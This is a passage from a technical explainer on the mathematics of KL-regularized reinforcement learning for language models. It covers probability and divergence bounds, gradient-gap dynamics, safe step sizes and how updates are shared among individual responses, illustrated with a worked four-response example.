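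The left-hand side is the smallest KL divergence from the reference that allows a given probability of a good response, measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. From $p_0 = 0.2$, reaching 0.9 requires at least 1.146 nats, and reaching 0.99 requires at least 1.540. Reaching 1 requires at least $-\ln p_0$, or 1.609 nats, which is the divergence of the conditioned reference.

Developers can apply this inequality to a KL divergence measured during training without knowing the reward or β. If a policy is 0.1 nats from a reference with $p_0 = 0.2$, its good-response probability is at most 0.395. The inequality also holds for averages over many prompts. This is because KL divergence is jointly convex, so the average of the per-prompt binary KL divergences between $p$ and $p_0$ is at least the binary KL divergence between the average $p$ and the average $p_0$.

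We can also limit the divergence itself. The reference has no KL penalty, so its objective is just its mean reward. If a policy π scores at least as well on the objective, then

$$\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r] \le R$$

so its divergence is at most $R/\beta$. This covers the best policy that a network can represent, provided the network can represent the reference, because that policy scores at least as well as the reference does. Training usually maximises an average over prompts, in which case the limit applies to the average divergence and a single prompt may exceed it.

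The log-odds limit doesn't apply to these policies. At β = 1 in the running example, the optimum can raise the log-odds by at most 1, to a good-response probability of 0.405. A policy with $p = 0.6$ and the reference's proportions within each set raises them by 1.79. This overshoots the optimum, but the policy's objective is 0.218, still better than the reference's 0.2. The divergence limit of 1 nat allows $p$ up to 0.857. With a binary reward, the gain in mean reward is $p - p_0$ rather than $R$, and using this in the inequality lowers the maximum $p$ to about 0.62.

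A limit on KL divergence restricts rare responses much less than the log-odds limit does. With a KL divergence of one nat, a set of responses with a reference probability of one in a million can rise to about 9.5%. At the exact optimum with $R/\beta = 1$, the same set could not exceed 2.7 in a million. The KL divergence stays small because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the policy's responses. The ratio for this set is about 95,000, but its logarithm is only 11.5, and the set makes up less than a tenth of the responses.

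Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, instead measure distance with a coverage coefficient, the average of the ratio itself over the policy's responses. In this example the coefficient is about 9,000. They argue that a KL penalty is too weak to keep a policy within the responses covered by a fixed set of comparisons, and add a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the ratio.

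### How far the optimum is from the reference

For the tilted policy there is another limit on the divergence, which is lower than $R/\beta$ when the penalty is fairly strong. Write $u = 1/\beta$ again. Taking the average of $\ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ under π* gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = u\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \ln Z$$

The derivative of $\ln Z$ with respect to $u$ is the mean reward under π*, and the derivative of that mean is the variance. When we differentiate the whole expression, the two mean-reward terms cancel and leave

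$$\frac{d}{du}\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = u\, \mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(r)$$

A quantity confined to an interval of length $R$ has a variance of at most $R^2/4$, which it reaches with half its probability at each end. The divergence is zero at $u = 0$, so integrating up to $1/\beta$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{R^2}{4} \cdot \frac{1}{2\beta^2} = \frac{R^2}{8\beta^2}$$

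This is smaller than $R/\beta$ when $R/\beta$ is below 8. With a two-valued reward, $-\ln p_0$ is also an upper limit, because the divergence rises toward that value, the divergence of the conditioned reference, as β falls toward zero. The table compares the three limits with the actual divergence in the running example.

| β | R/β | R²/(8β²) | −ln p0 | Actual KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 1.609 | 0.109 |
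| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.609 | 0.474 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 1.609 | 1.266 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12.5 | 1.609 | 1.607 |

The quadratic limit is a good estimate when the penalty is strong, and $-\ln p_0$ is a good one when it is weak. For a graded reward, the weak-penalty limit is minus the logarithm of the reference policy's total probability on the highest-scoring responses. This limit is often unknown and may be very large.

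The variance argument also bounds how much training can improve the objective. By the distribution-matching identity, the gap between the optimum and the reference is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \pi^*)$, with the arguments in the opposite order. That divergence is also at most $R^2/(8\beta^2)$, so the gap is at most $R^2/(8\beta)$. In the running example at β = 1, the bound is 0.125 and the actual gap is 0.095. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proves a version for decisions over many steps. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and $H$ is the effective number of steps, the reference falls short of the optimum by at most $H^3/(8\beta)$. So with a strong enough penalty, the reference is close to optimal before anyone collects data.

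### Rare good responses and leftover bad ones

Even a large increase in log-odds can leave good responses rare if they were rare enough under the reference policy. With a two-valued reward and Δ/β = 10, the odds of a good response are multiplied by about 22,000. This makes $p^*$ 0.9955 if the reference policy gives a good response 1% of the time, 0.69 if it does so once in ten thousand attempts, and only 0.022 if it does so once in a million. Starting from one in a million, Δ/β has to be 13.8 to reach 50% and 16.0 to reach 90%. Each further tenfold drop in the reference probability adds 2.3 to the required Δ/β.

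Developers often use values of β that make the limit much looser than this. With β = 0.02 and a reward gap of 1, Δ/β is 50, so a good set with a reference probability of $10^{-20}$ would have a probability of 98% at the optimum. But training learns from responses that the model samples, and it would need about $10^{20}$ samples to find the first good one. At a small β, the optimum therefore rarely explains why good responses stay improbable on hard prompts.

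The bound also sets a minimum on the odds of bad responses. If their odds start at 1 to 99 and $R/\beta$ is 10, their optimal odds are at least $e^{-10}/99$, or about 4.6 in ten million. In a billion responses to such prompts, we would still expect at least about 460 bad ones. Reducing the rate to one in a trillion would require $R/\beta$ to be at least 23. The minimum is above zero for any positive β and any finite range, so a developer who needs a particular output never to appear has to block it by other means, such as a filter on the model's responses.

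By the formula for π*, a response with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero. Language models don't produce exact zeros, but a long, unfamiliar response can easily have a probability of $10^{-50}$. At $R/\beta = 10$, the optimal policy can raise that to at most about $2 \times 10^{-46}$, which is still negligible in practice. All these limits are relative to a fixed reference. If a developer replaces the reference during training, the limits apply again from the new one, so the total change can be larger.

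### Uses in learning theory

Researchers have used the ratio bound to study how many human comparisons a learner needs. People often compare responses from the reference, but the learned policy may respond quite differently. Without a KL penalty, the best policy might always give a response that the reference almost never produces, and the comparisons would contain almost no information about that response.

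The penalty rules this out at the optimum. If $e(y)$ is the squared error of the estimated reward, then for rewards between 0 and 1

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[ \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\, e(y) \right] \le e^{1/\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e]$$

An estimate that is accurate on the reference policy's responses is therefore also accurate, up to a known factor, on the responses of any policy that could be optimal.

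Wu and colleagues use this to simplify the learning algorithm. Standard methods add a bonus for uncertain responses to encourage the learner to try them, but calculating it can take a lot of computation. Their algorithm works without this bonus. Each round, it compares one response from the current policy with one from the reference, refits the reward to all comparisons so far and adopts the tilted policy for the fitted reward. They prove that regret, the total shortfall in the objective over $T$ rounds, grows only in proportion to $\log T$, compared with the usual $\sqrt{T}$ without a KL penalty.

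*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, by Zhao, Ye and colleagues, proves that a learner can get within a small distance ε of the best objective using a number of samples proportional to $1/\epsilon$, where earlier analyses gave $1/\epsilon^2$. The faster rate comes from the shape of the objective near its maximum. A policy's shortfall is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$, which for small errors in the estimated reward is about the variance of those errors divided by $2\beta$. The errors typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ samples, so their variance and the shortfall shrink in proportion to $1/n$.

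The ratio bound makes these guarantees very weak when β is small. The number of comparisons that Wu and colleagues require for learning from a fixed dataset includes the factor $(6/\beta)\,e^{2/\beta + 1}$, which is about 120 at β = 1 and about $8 \times 10^{19}$ at β = 0.05. In their simulations, the simple algorithm did almost as well as methods with a bonus, but the simulations used β = 1 and only six possible actions, so they provide little evidence about weak penalties.

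The exponential factor may come from the simple algorithm or its analysis rather than from the problem. In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analyse an algorithm that does add a bonus and find that its regret grows only in proportion to $1/\beta$. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better. However, their bound is proportional to the number of possible actions, which is far too large if every possible text counts as an action. Liu obtains guarantees that don't depend on the reference, but he assumes that the learner can request data about any action. In RLHF the data usually come from what a model writes, so the theory needs some form of coverage.

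### Where the limits do not apply

All the limits that involve $R$ require a finite range, which some rewards have by design. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, for example, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) train a model to reduce how much users edit, and assume a maximum edit cost, which serves as $R$. But a reward model trained on comparisons can in principle output any number. Its scores may span a much narrower range on a sample of responses than on all possible responses, and a rare response with an extreme score could then gain more probability than a limit computed from the sample allows. If very high scores are common enough, $Z$ is infinite and there is no optimum. Clipping the scores to a fixed interval gives a known $R$.

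The limits from $R$ and β also apply only to prompts on which training imposes the penalty. A network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on mathematics can change its answers to medical questions. If the training prompts contain no medical questions, the penalty doesn't measure that change. The data-processing inequality applies to any two distributions, so developers can still measure the KL divergence on the medical prompts and use it to bound how much the probability of a good response has changed.

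Unfinished training can fall outside the limits in either direction. A run that stops early may leave $p$ close to $p_0$, even if every good response scores far above every bad one. If updates are too large, a run can end with a lower objective than the reference, and the divergence limit of $R/\beta$ then no longer holds. In the running example at β = 1, a policy that always answers B has a good-response probability of 1, but its divergence is 3.0 nats and its objective is −2.0, compared with 0.2 for the reference.

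## How does a gradient step change the total probability of good responses?

Training moves a policy towards the optimum in many small steps, and a run may stop long before reaching it. How quickly the probability of good responses rises during training depends on the gradient of the objective, the direction in parameter space in which the objective increases fastest.

### The policy gradient with the penalty inside it

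Write $\theta$ for the policy's parameters and $\rho(y) = r(y) - \beta \ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ for the penalised reward, so that the objective is $J = \sum_y \pi(y)\rho(y)$. The product rule gives two sums:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \rho(y)\, \nabla \pi(y) + \sum_y \pi(y)\, \nabla \rho(y)$$

The reward and the reference don't depend on $\theta$, so $\nabla \rho(y) = -\beta \nabla \ln \pi(y)$. The second sum is then $-\beta \sum_y \nabla \pi(y)$, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \ln \pi$, what remains is an average over the policy's own responses:

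$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \rho(y)\, \nabla \ln \pi(y) \right]$$

The vector $\nabla \ln \pi(y)$ is the log-probability gradient of the response $y$. Moving the parameters along it makes $y$ more likely. A training step samples some responses and adds up their log-probability gradients, each weighted by that response's penalised reward. This is the same formula as for plain reward, with the penalised reward substituted for the plain one.

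Log-probability gradients average to zero over the policy's responses, again because the probabilities add up to 1. We can therefore subtract the same constant from every $\rho(y)$ without changing the average gradient. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows this for constants that depend only on the prompt. Subtracting the mean penalised reward gives the advantage, $A(y) = \rho(y) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\rho]$.

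At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so every log ratio is zero and β has no effect on the first step. In the running example, A and B start with an advantage of 0.8, and C and D start with −0.2.

### The gradient gap

Let $g^+$ be the average log-probability gradient over the policy's good responses and $g^-$ the average over its bad ones. Differentiating $p$ gives

$$\nabla p = \sum_{y \in G} \pi(y)\, \nabla \ln \pi(y) = p\, g^+$$

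The average over all responses is zero, so $p\,g^+ + (1-p)\,g^- = 0$. Subtracting $p$ times this identity from the right-hand side leaves

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)(g^+ - g^-)$$

*On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (Suk and Duan, 2026) calls $g^+ - g^-$ the gradient gap. The derivative of the log-odds with respect to $p$ is $1/(p(1-p))$, so the gradient gap is exactly the gradient of the log-odds. This holds for any network, however its responses share parameters.

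If each response has its own free parameter, a logit $\theta(y)$, with $\pi(y)$ proportional to $e^{\theta(y)}$, then the log-odds are $\ln \sum_{G} e^{\theta(y)} - \ln \sum_{B} e^{\theta(y)}$, where $B$ is the set of bad responses. The derivative with respect to a response's logit is that response's share of the probability in its own set, with a minus sign if the response is bad. In the running example, the gap is therefore (0.75, 0.25, −0.75, −0.25) for A, B, C and D. Multiplying it by $p(1-p) = 0.16$ gives the gradient of $p$, and a step along this gradient with a learning rate of 0.1 raises $p$ from 0.2 to 0.2032.

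### How large a step is safe?

The gradient describes only very small steps. Suk and Duan work out how far a step can go before the approximation fails, for rewards of 0 and 1 and no KL penalty. Suppose an update moves the parameters a distance η in a direction $w$ of length 1, and let $m = w \cdot (g^+ - g^-)$ measure how well that direction agrees with the gap. The log-odds then change by about $\eta m$, with an error of at most $(L + 8\kappa^2)\eta^2$. Here κ is an upper limit on the length of any response's log-probability gradient, and $L$ limits how fast that gradient changes as the parameters move. If

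$$\eta \le \frac{m}{2(L + 8\kappa^2)}$$

and η is also at most $1/(2\sqrt{L})$, the error is no more than half the gain, so the log-odds rise by at least $\eta m/2$. If $m$ stays above some positive value, a small enough fixed step makes $1-p$ shrink exponentially. If the products $\eta m$ and the squares of η both have finite sums over the whole run, the log-odds can rise only by a finite amount and $p$ stays below 1.

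They also construct a problem in which $m$ is always positive, but steps that are too large lower $p$ every time, until $p$ approaches zero. The harmful steps in that problem start at $60m/(L + \kappa^2)$. The authors call the threshold sharp because the safe and harmful limits depend on $m$, $L$ and $\kappa$ in essentially the same way. Under the conditions of the construction, however, the harmful limit is 540 to 960 times the safe one.

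The safe limit can be much lower than it needs to be. In the running example with free logits, κ is $\sqrt{2}$, $L$ is 1/2 and $m$ is 1.118 for a step straight along the gap, so the theorem guarantees an improvement for steps up to 0.034 long. A step 100 times as long in the same direction would still raise $p$, to 0.91.

Overshooting is more of a danger when responses share parameters. Suppose the only parameter we can change lowers C's logit by 1 and raises D's by 2 for each unit we add to it. C has three quarters of the bad probability, so the average bad logit falls by 0.25 per unit and the gradient of $p$ is positive. Adding 0.1 raises $p$ to 0.203, but adding 1 lowers it to 0.105, because D's unnormalised probability grows exponentially and gains more than C's loses. Any step longer than about 0.26 lowers $p$.

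Suk and Duan attribute this kind of failure to the second-order term in the log-odds. This term is negative if the update's first-order changes to log-probabilities vary more among bad responses than among good ones. They expect this to be common in language models, because there are usually many different wrong answers and only a few kinds of right one.

Suk and Duan's token-level version of the theorem also accounts for response length. The safe step size shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the typical number of tokens, and roughly in proportion to $1-p$ as $p$ approaches 1. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) scores each sampled response against the mean and standard deviation of rewards in its group, and its standard form also divides by response length. Its steps therefore scale correctly with length, but near $p = 1$ they shrink only in proportion to $\sqrt{1-p}$,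 which is too slow to meet the condition. Suk and Duan suggest that this may be why some runs level off below 100%.

They tested the theory on a bandit problem, where each episode is a single choice from a fixed set of actions, in this case 100, with only one correct in each context. They trained with exact gradients and a step size of 0.1. Across 500 test contexts, the success rate plotted against the accumulated sum of $\eta m$ followed a logistic curve, as the log-odds formula predicts. Some contexts improved exponentially and others hardly at all. They found a similar relationship when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, with GRPO on three sets of problems. This is weaker evidence, because they estimated $m$ from the gradient using a formula that contains the success rate, so the two quantities are not independent. Neither experiment shows where the step-size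 threshold lies.

### The path of the log-odds

With very small steps, we can treat training as continuous and follow the log-odds exactly. Let $t$ be the learning rate times the number of steps. The path of the log-odds depends on whether we use an ordinary gradient, which treats a change of 1 in any parameter as equally large, or a natural gradient, which corrects for how strongly each parameter changes the output distribution.

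With free logits, the ordinary gradient changes each logit in proportion to $\pi(y)A(y)$, so improbable responses get small updates. The natural gradient removes the factor $\pi(y)$, which gives

$$\frac{d \ln \pi(y)}{dt} = A(y) = \rho(y) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\rho]$$

Without a penalty, this is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, as *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) points out.

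Now take a two-valued reward with gap Δ, and start from the reference. All good responses have the same advantage at first, so their log-probabilities grow at the same rate, their log ratios stay equal and so do their advantages. The same holds for bad responses. Subtracting the equation for any bad response from the equation for any good one removes the mean penalised reward and leaves

$$\frac{d\ell}{dt} = \Delta - \beta(\ell - \ell_0)$$

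where $\ell$ is the log-odds of a good response and $\ell_0$ its value under the reference. The reward pushes the log-odds up at a constant rate Δ, and the penalty pulls them back in proportion to how far they have moved. The solution is

$$\ell(t) = \ell_0 + \frac{\Delta}{\beta}\left(1 - e^{-\beta t}\right)$$

The table gives the good-response probability in the running example, where Δ is 1.

| Time t | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0 |
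|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.270 | 0.286 | 0.292 |
| 1 | 0.320 | 0.377 | 0.405 |
| 2 | 0.372 | 0.547 | 0.649 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.758 | 0.932 |
| 8 | 0.405 | 0.888 | 0.999 |
| Limit | 0.405 | 0.932 | 1 |

The three runs begin almost identically because Δ sets the initial speed. A smaller β raises the limit, but the policy takes longer to approach it because the remaining distance in log-odds halves every $0.693/\beta$ units of time. A short run may therefore show little sign of a change in β.

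Stopping training early has the same effect as a stronger penalty. At time $t$, the log-odds equal those of a fully trained policy with penalty weight $\beta/(1 - e^{-\beta t})$, or $1/t$ if the original run has no penalty. In the table, the unpenalised run reaches 0.405 at $t = 1$, which is also the limit for β = 1. So even in this idealised case, we can't tell from the final success rate alone whether the penalty or the length of the run limited the policy's improvement.

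Discrete steps give nearly the same path. Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* that each exact natural-gradient step multiplies the remaining distance to the optimal logits by $1 - \eta\beta$, where η is now the learning rate. (They write γ for the penalty weight and use β for something else.) After $k$ steps from the reference, the log-odds have therefore risen by $(\Delta/\beta)(1 - (1-\eta\beta)^k)$, and they never overshoot their optimal value if $\eta\beta$ is below 1.

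With sampled responses, the logits follow this path only on average. Wang and colleagues estimate a natural gradient by dividing each sampled response's reward by that response's probability, so a rare correct response can cause a very large jump in the logits.

They use the exact path to study momentum, an optimiser setting that averages each gradient with earlier ones. Along the path, every gradient points the same way and is shorter than the one before, so including older gradients speeds up training as long as the policy doesn't overshoot. Sampling noise can hide the benefit. In a simulation with 3 rewarded and 7 unrewarded actions and a learning rate of 1/4096, a conventional momentum coefficient of 0.9 gave an average gain of only 0.05 standard deviations, while raising the coefficient to match the small learning rate increased the gain to 3.8. When they trained the language model Qwen2.5-32B,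 raising the coefficient from 0.9 to $1 - 10^{-9}$ increased average validation accuracy from 44.3% to 46.1%. That agrees with the theory, but the run used GRPO and a standard optimiser rather than natural gradients, so it supports the log-odds equation only indirectly.

Ordinary gradients take longer when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. With just one good and one bad response, the gradient gap is (1, −1), and the log-odds follow

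$$\frac{d\ell}{dt} = 2p(1-p)\left[\Delta - \beta(\ell - \ell_0)\right]$$

The bracketed term is the same as before, so the end point is the same, but the factor $2p(1-p)$ is at most 1/2 and approaches zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. Without a penalty and with Δ = 1, raising $p$ from 0.2 to 0.5 takes 3.3 units of time, raising it from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 54, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.99 takes another 54. With natural gradients, these three changes take 1.4, 4.6 and 4.6 units.

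### Where reward and penalty balance

The log-odds stop changing when $\beta(\ell - \ell_0) = \Delta$. This is the optimum derived earlier, where every response has the same penalised reward. In the running example at β = 0.5, the probabilities of A and B have been multiplied by 3.24 and those of C and D by 0.44, so the penalised rewards are $1 - 0.5 \ln 3.24$ and $0 - 0.5 \ln 0.44$, both about 0.41. All the advantages are therefore zero, so even an update based on a single sampled response leaves the policy unchanged.

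The simple balance between Δ and $\beta(\ell - \ell_0)$ assumes that the policy has kept the reference's proportions within the good and bad sets. In general, natural gradients change the log-odds at a rate equal to the average penalised reward of good responses minus that of bad ones. For a two-valued reward this is

$$\frac{d\ell}{dt} = \Delta - \beta(\ell - \ell_0) - \beta\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_G, \pi_{\text{ref},G}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_B, \pi_{\text{ref},B})\right]$$

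where the subscripts $G$ and $B$ mark the distributions within each set. Suppose β is 1 and a policy already has the optimal total of 0.405, but nearly all of it is on A. The first two terms cancel, and the distorted split between A and B contributes about −0.29. The good-response probability therefore falls below its optimal value at first and returns only as B recovers its share. Rad and colleagues derive the same correction. However, they combine it with a reward term for ordinary gradients, so the balance point of their full equation depends on the learning rate and is not the tilted policy.

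Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, turn equal penalised reward into a training loss. For a group of $m$ responses to the same prompt with penalised rewards $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_m$, the loss is

$$\beta \ln\left( \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^m e^{\rho_i/\beta} \right) - \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^m \rho_i$$

The loss is zero if all the penalised rewards in the group are equal, and positive otherwise. At the start of training with β = 1, a group consisting of A and C has penalised rewards of 1 and 0, and the loss is 0.12. Reducing the loss raises the probability of A and lowers that of C.

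The test applies to a response from any policy, so the loss is useful for samples from an older version of the model, which are common in large training runs. Policy-gradient methods often correct for older samples by weighting each response by the ratio of its new to its old probability. The new loss doesn't need these ratios, which can vary enormously for long responses. If the samples come from the current policy, the loss's average for very large groups is exactly the policy's shortfall from the maximum objective.

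Qwen3-1.7B-Base reached an average accuracy of 46.6% on five sets of maths problems when trained with Zhang and Zhang's method, compared with 42.6% with GRPO and 45.1% with AGRO, an earlier method that minimises the variance of the same penalised rewards. The advantage over GRPO is hard to interpret because Zhang and Zhang replaced the reference with the current policy every 160 updates for their method and AGRO but kept GRPO's reference fixed. With a fixed reference, their method reached only 33.0%.

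That low result may occur because the log ratio of a long response adds up over many tokens, until the KL penalty offsets some of the reward in each update. Replacing the reference resets these log ratios to zero. The optimum itself is a less likely explanation. The experiment used β = 0.01 and rewards of 0 and 1, so even with a fixed reference the optimum would add 100 to the log-odds on every training prompt.

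### Why spreading probability over many responses slows learning

Natural gradients change $p$ at the same rate however the good probability divides among individual responses, as long as the policy keeps the reference's proportions. With ordinary gradients the division matters. Take free logits, rewards of 0 and 1 and no penalty. The parameters move along $\nabla p$, so $p$ rises at a rate equal to the squared length of that gradient. From the gradient gap, the derivative of $p$ with respect to a logit is $(1-p)\pi(y)$ for a good response and $-p\,\pi(y)$ for a bad one. Squaring and adding these gives

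$$\frac{dp}{dt} = (1-p)^2 \sum_{y \in G} \pi(y)^2 + p^2 \sum_{y \in B} \pi(y)^2$$

In the running example, the squared probabilities sum to $0.15^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.025$ for good responses and $0.6^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.40$ for bad ones. The total probability of good responses therefore starts rising at a rate of $0.64 \times 0.025 + 0.04 \times 0.40 = 0.016 + 0.016 = 0.032$, which agrees with the rise from 0.2 to 0.2032 after a step of 0.1. If a single good response had probability 0.2 and a single bad response had probability 0.8, the rate would be 0.051. With natural gradients, the rate would be 0.16 in both cases.

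The slowdown occurs because each response's probability is squared in the rate. The probability scales both the update to the response's logit and the effect of that logit on $p$. If the good probability is divided equally among 100 responses, together they contribute a hundredth as much to the rate as a single response holding all of it would. Training can still raise $p$ by making a few common bad responses less likely, but this is also slow if the bad probability is spread across many responses.

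Rad and colleagues obtain the same sums for GRPO, apart from a factor that comes from dividing by the standard deviation. They write the sums using each response's share of the probability in its set, good or bad. The squares of these shares add up to 2 when each set has one response, and to $1/K + 1/M$ when the probability is spread evenly within sets of $K$ good and $M$ bad responses. With 1,000 of each, $p$ moves a thousand times more slowly than with one of each. The shares change during training, so the rate at the start doesn't predict the whole path.

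### What changes when responses share parameters

In a real network, correct proofs that differ only in wording share parameters, so an update that makes one more likely will usually make the others more likely too. If all good responses shared one logit and all bad responses another, $p$ would rise as quickly as with just two responses. Rad and colleagues therefore apply their equations to groups of responses that follow the same line of reasoning, treating each group as a single choice. The slowdown in a real model then depends on how much the required changes to the network differ between good responses.

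Sharing parameters across responses can also hold back the good-response probability. Correct and incorrect answers often share most of their steps, and if their log-probability gradients are similar, the gradient gap is small. Training can also stop before the penalised rewards are equal, because the products of the advantages and the log-probability gradients can average to zero even when the individual advantages are not zero.

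Parameters also link different prompts. If a small step raises $p$ on prompt $x$, it changes the log-odds on another prompt $x'$ by about

$$\eta\, p_x(1-p_x)\,(g_x^+ - g_x^-) \cdot (g_{x'}^+ - g_{x'}^-)$$

The effect is positive if the two gradient gaps point in broadly similar directions and negative if they point in broadly opposite ones. An update that raises average success over a batch can therefore lower success on some of the batch's prompts. It can also raise success on prompts outside the training set. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B only on maths problems, and its average score on other kinds of reasoning rose from 33.8 to 43.8.

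*LearnAlign* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same first-order reasoning to choose training problems. It favours problems whose gradients agree with those of many others, and weights each by $p(1-p)$ so that problems the model almost always or almost never solves count for little. A model trained on 1,000 problems chosen this way averaged 42.4% on five benchmarks, compared with 44.9% after training on all 17,000. Much of the improvement on one problem evidently carries over to others, although the experiment doesn't test how accurately the formula predicts any single step.

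## How is the gradient divided among individual responses?

A gradient step can raise the total probability of good responses even if it makes a particular good response less likely or a particular bad one more likely. The change in each response's probability depends on its advantage, how likely the policy already was to produce it, and, in a real network, which other responses resemble it.

### One logit per response

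Consider again a policy in which each response has its own free logit. Raising the logit of response $z$ by a small amount ε raises its own log-probability by $(1-\pi(z))\epsilon$ and lowers every other response's by $\pi(z)\epsilon$, because the probabilities must still sum to 1. Substituting this into the policy gradient gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta(z)} = \pi(z)\left(\rho(z) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\rho]\right) = \pi(z)A(z)$$

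The gradient for each response's logit is the response's probability times its advantage. In the running example, the advantages at the first step are 0.8 for A and B and −0.2 for C and D, so the logit gradients are 0.12 for A, 0.04 for B, −0.12 for C and −0.04 for D.

These are not yet changes in log-probability. To get those, we subtract the policy's average logit change from each response's own:

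$$\frac{d \ln \pi(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)A(y) - \sum_z \pi(z)^2 A(z)$$

In the example, the average is $0.018 + 0.002 - 0.072 - 0.008 = -0.06$, so each log-probability rises 0.06 faster than its logit. The table gives the rates per unit of learning rate and compares them with those of the natural gradient.

| Response | Logit gradient | Log-probability, ordinary gradient | Probability, ordinary gradient | Log-probability, natural gradient | Probability, natural gradient |
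|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.12 | +0.18 | +0.027 | +0.8 | +0.12 |
| B | +0.04 | +0.10 | +0.005 | +0.8 | +0.04 |
| C | −0.12 | −0.06 | −0.036 | −0.2 | −0.12 |
| D | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.004 | −0.2 | −0.04 |

The ordinary gradient makes D more likely even though D is a bad response. It lowers D's logit by 0.04, but it lowers C's by 0.12, and C has so much of the probability that the probability-weighted average logit falls by more than D's. C loses 0.036 of probability, of which 0.027 goes to A, 0.005 to B and 0.004 to D.

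With rewards of 0 and 1 and no penalty, a bad response gains whenever its probability is below

$$\sum_{z \in B} \pi(z)^2 - \frac{1-p}{p} \sum_{z \in G} \pi(z)^2$$

where $B$ is again the set of bad responses. At the start this is $0.40 - 4 \times 0.025 = 0.30$. C is above the threshold and D is below it. If a prompt has one common wrong answer and hundreds of rare ones, all the rare ones can gain at first.

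In the running example, the effect is small and temporary. With the ordinary gradient and no penalty, D's probability peaks at about 0.2035, when $p$ reaches 0.26, and then falls. With the natural gradient, it falls from the start.

### Two equally good responses

The logit gradients sum to $p(1-p)$ over the good set and $-p(1-p)$ over the bad set, or 0.16 and −0.16 in the example. Each response's share of its set's total gradient equals its share of the set's probability, so A gets three quarters of the good set's gradient and B gets a quarter, although both earn the same reward.

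A's log-probability therefore rises faster than B's, by $(1-p)(\pi(A) - \pi(B))$, or 0.08 at the start. A begins three times as likely as B, and without a penalty the ratio reaches 3.6 after two units of time. Later, B can lose probability. Suppose training has brought A to 0.60, B to 0.05, C to 0.25 and D to 0.10. B's log-probability now falls at a rate of 0.062, while A's rises at 0.130 and $p$ rises at 0.075. B's logit is still rising, but A's rises so much faster that B's probability falls.

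The KL penalty eventually reverses A's gain over B. As A's probability grows relative to the reference, its penalised reward falls and its advantage drops below B's. At β = 1, the ratio of A to B climbs from 3 to a peak of about 3.9 after roughly seven units of time. At the peak, A's advantage is 0.09 and B's is 0.34, which offsets A's higher probability, so their logits rise equally fast. The ratio afterwards falls back to 3 at the optimum. A run that stops at seven units would leave A with a larger share than the tilted policy gives it, purely because A started out more common.

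### What a single sample changes

The rates above are averages over all possible responses, but real training updates the policy on only a few samples per prompt. B would be missing from two out of three groups of eight responses. The probability of an unsampled response changes only indirectly, through normalisation and, in a real network, through parameters shared with the sampled responses.

With free logits we can calculate the indirect effect exactly. If the sample is a single response $y$, the log-probability of any other response $z$ changes at the rate

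$$A(y)\left(Q - \pi(y) - \pi(z)\right), \qquad Q = \sum_{y'} \pi(y')^2$$

and that of $y$ itself at $A(y)(1 + Q - 2\pi(y))$. In the running example $Q$ is 0.425. The next table shows how each possible draw changes the four probabilities at the first step, using the exact advantages.

| Sample | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C | Change in D | Change in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.135 | +0.009 | −0.156 | +0.012 | +0.144 |
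| B | +0.027 | +0.053 | −0.108 | +0.028 | +0.080 |
| C | +0.010 | +0.002 | −0.027 | +0.015 | +0.012 |
| D | −0.002 | −0.002 | +0.045 | −0.041 | −0.004 |

Weighting the rows by how often each response appears gives the earlier average rates, including the rise of 0.032 in $p$, but the individual rows differ considerably from that average. When the sample is C, more than half the probability it loses goes to D, the other wrong answer. When the sample is D, both good responses lose probability and C gains, so penalising a wrong answer makes the policy slightly worse.

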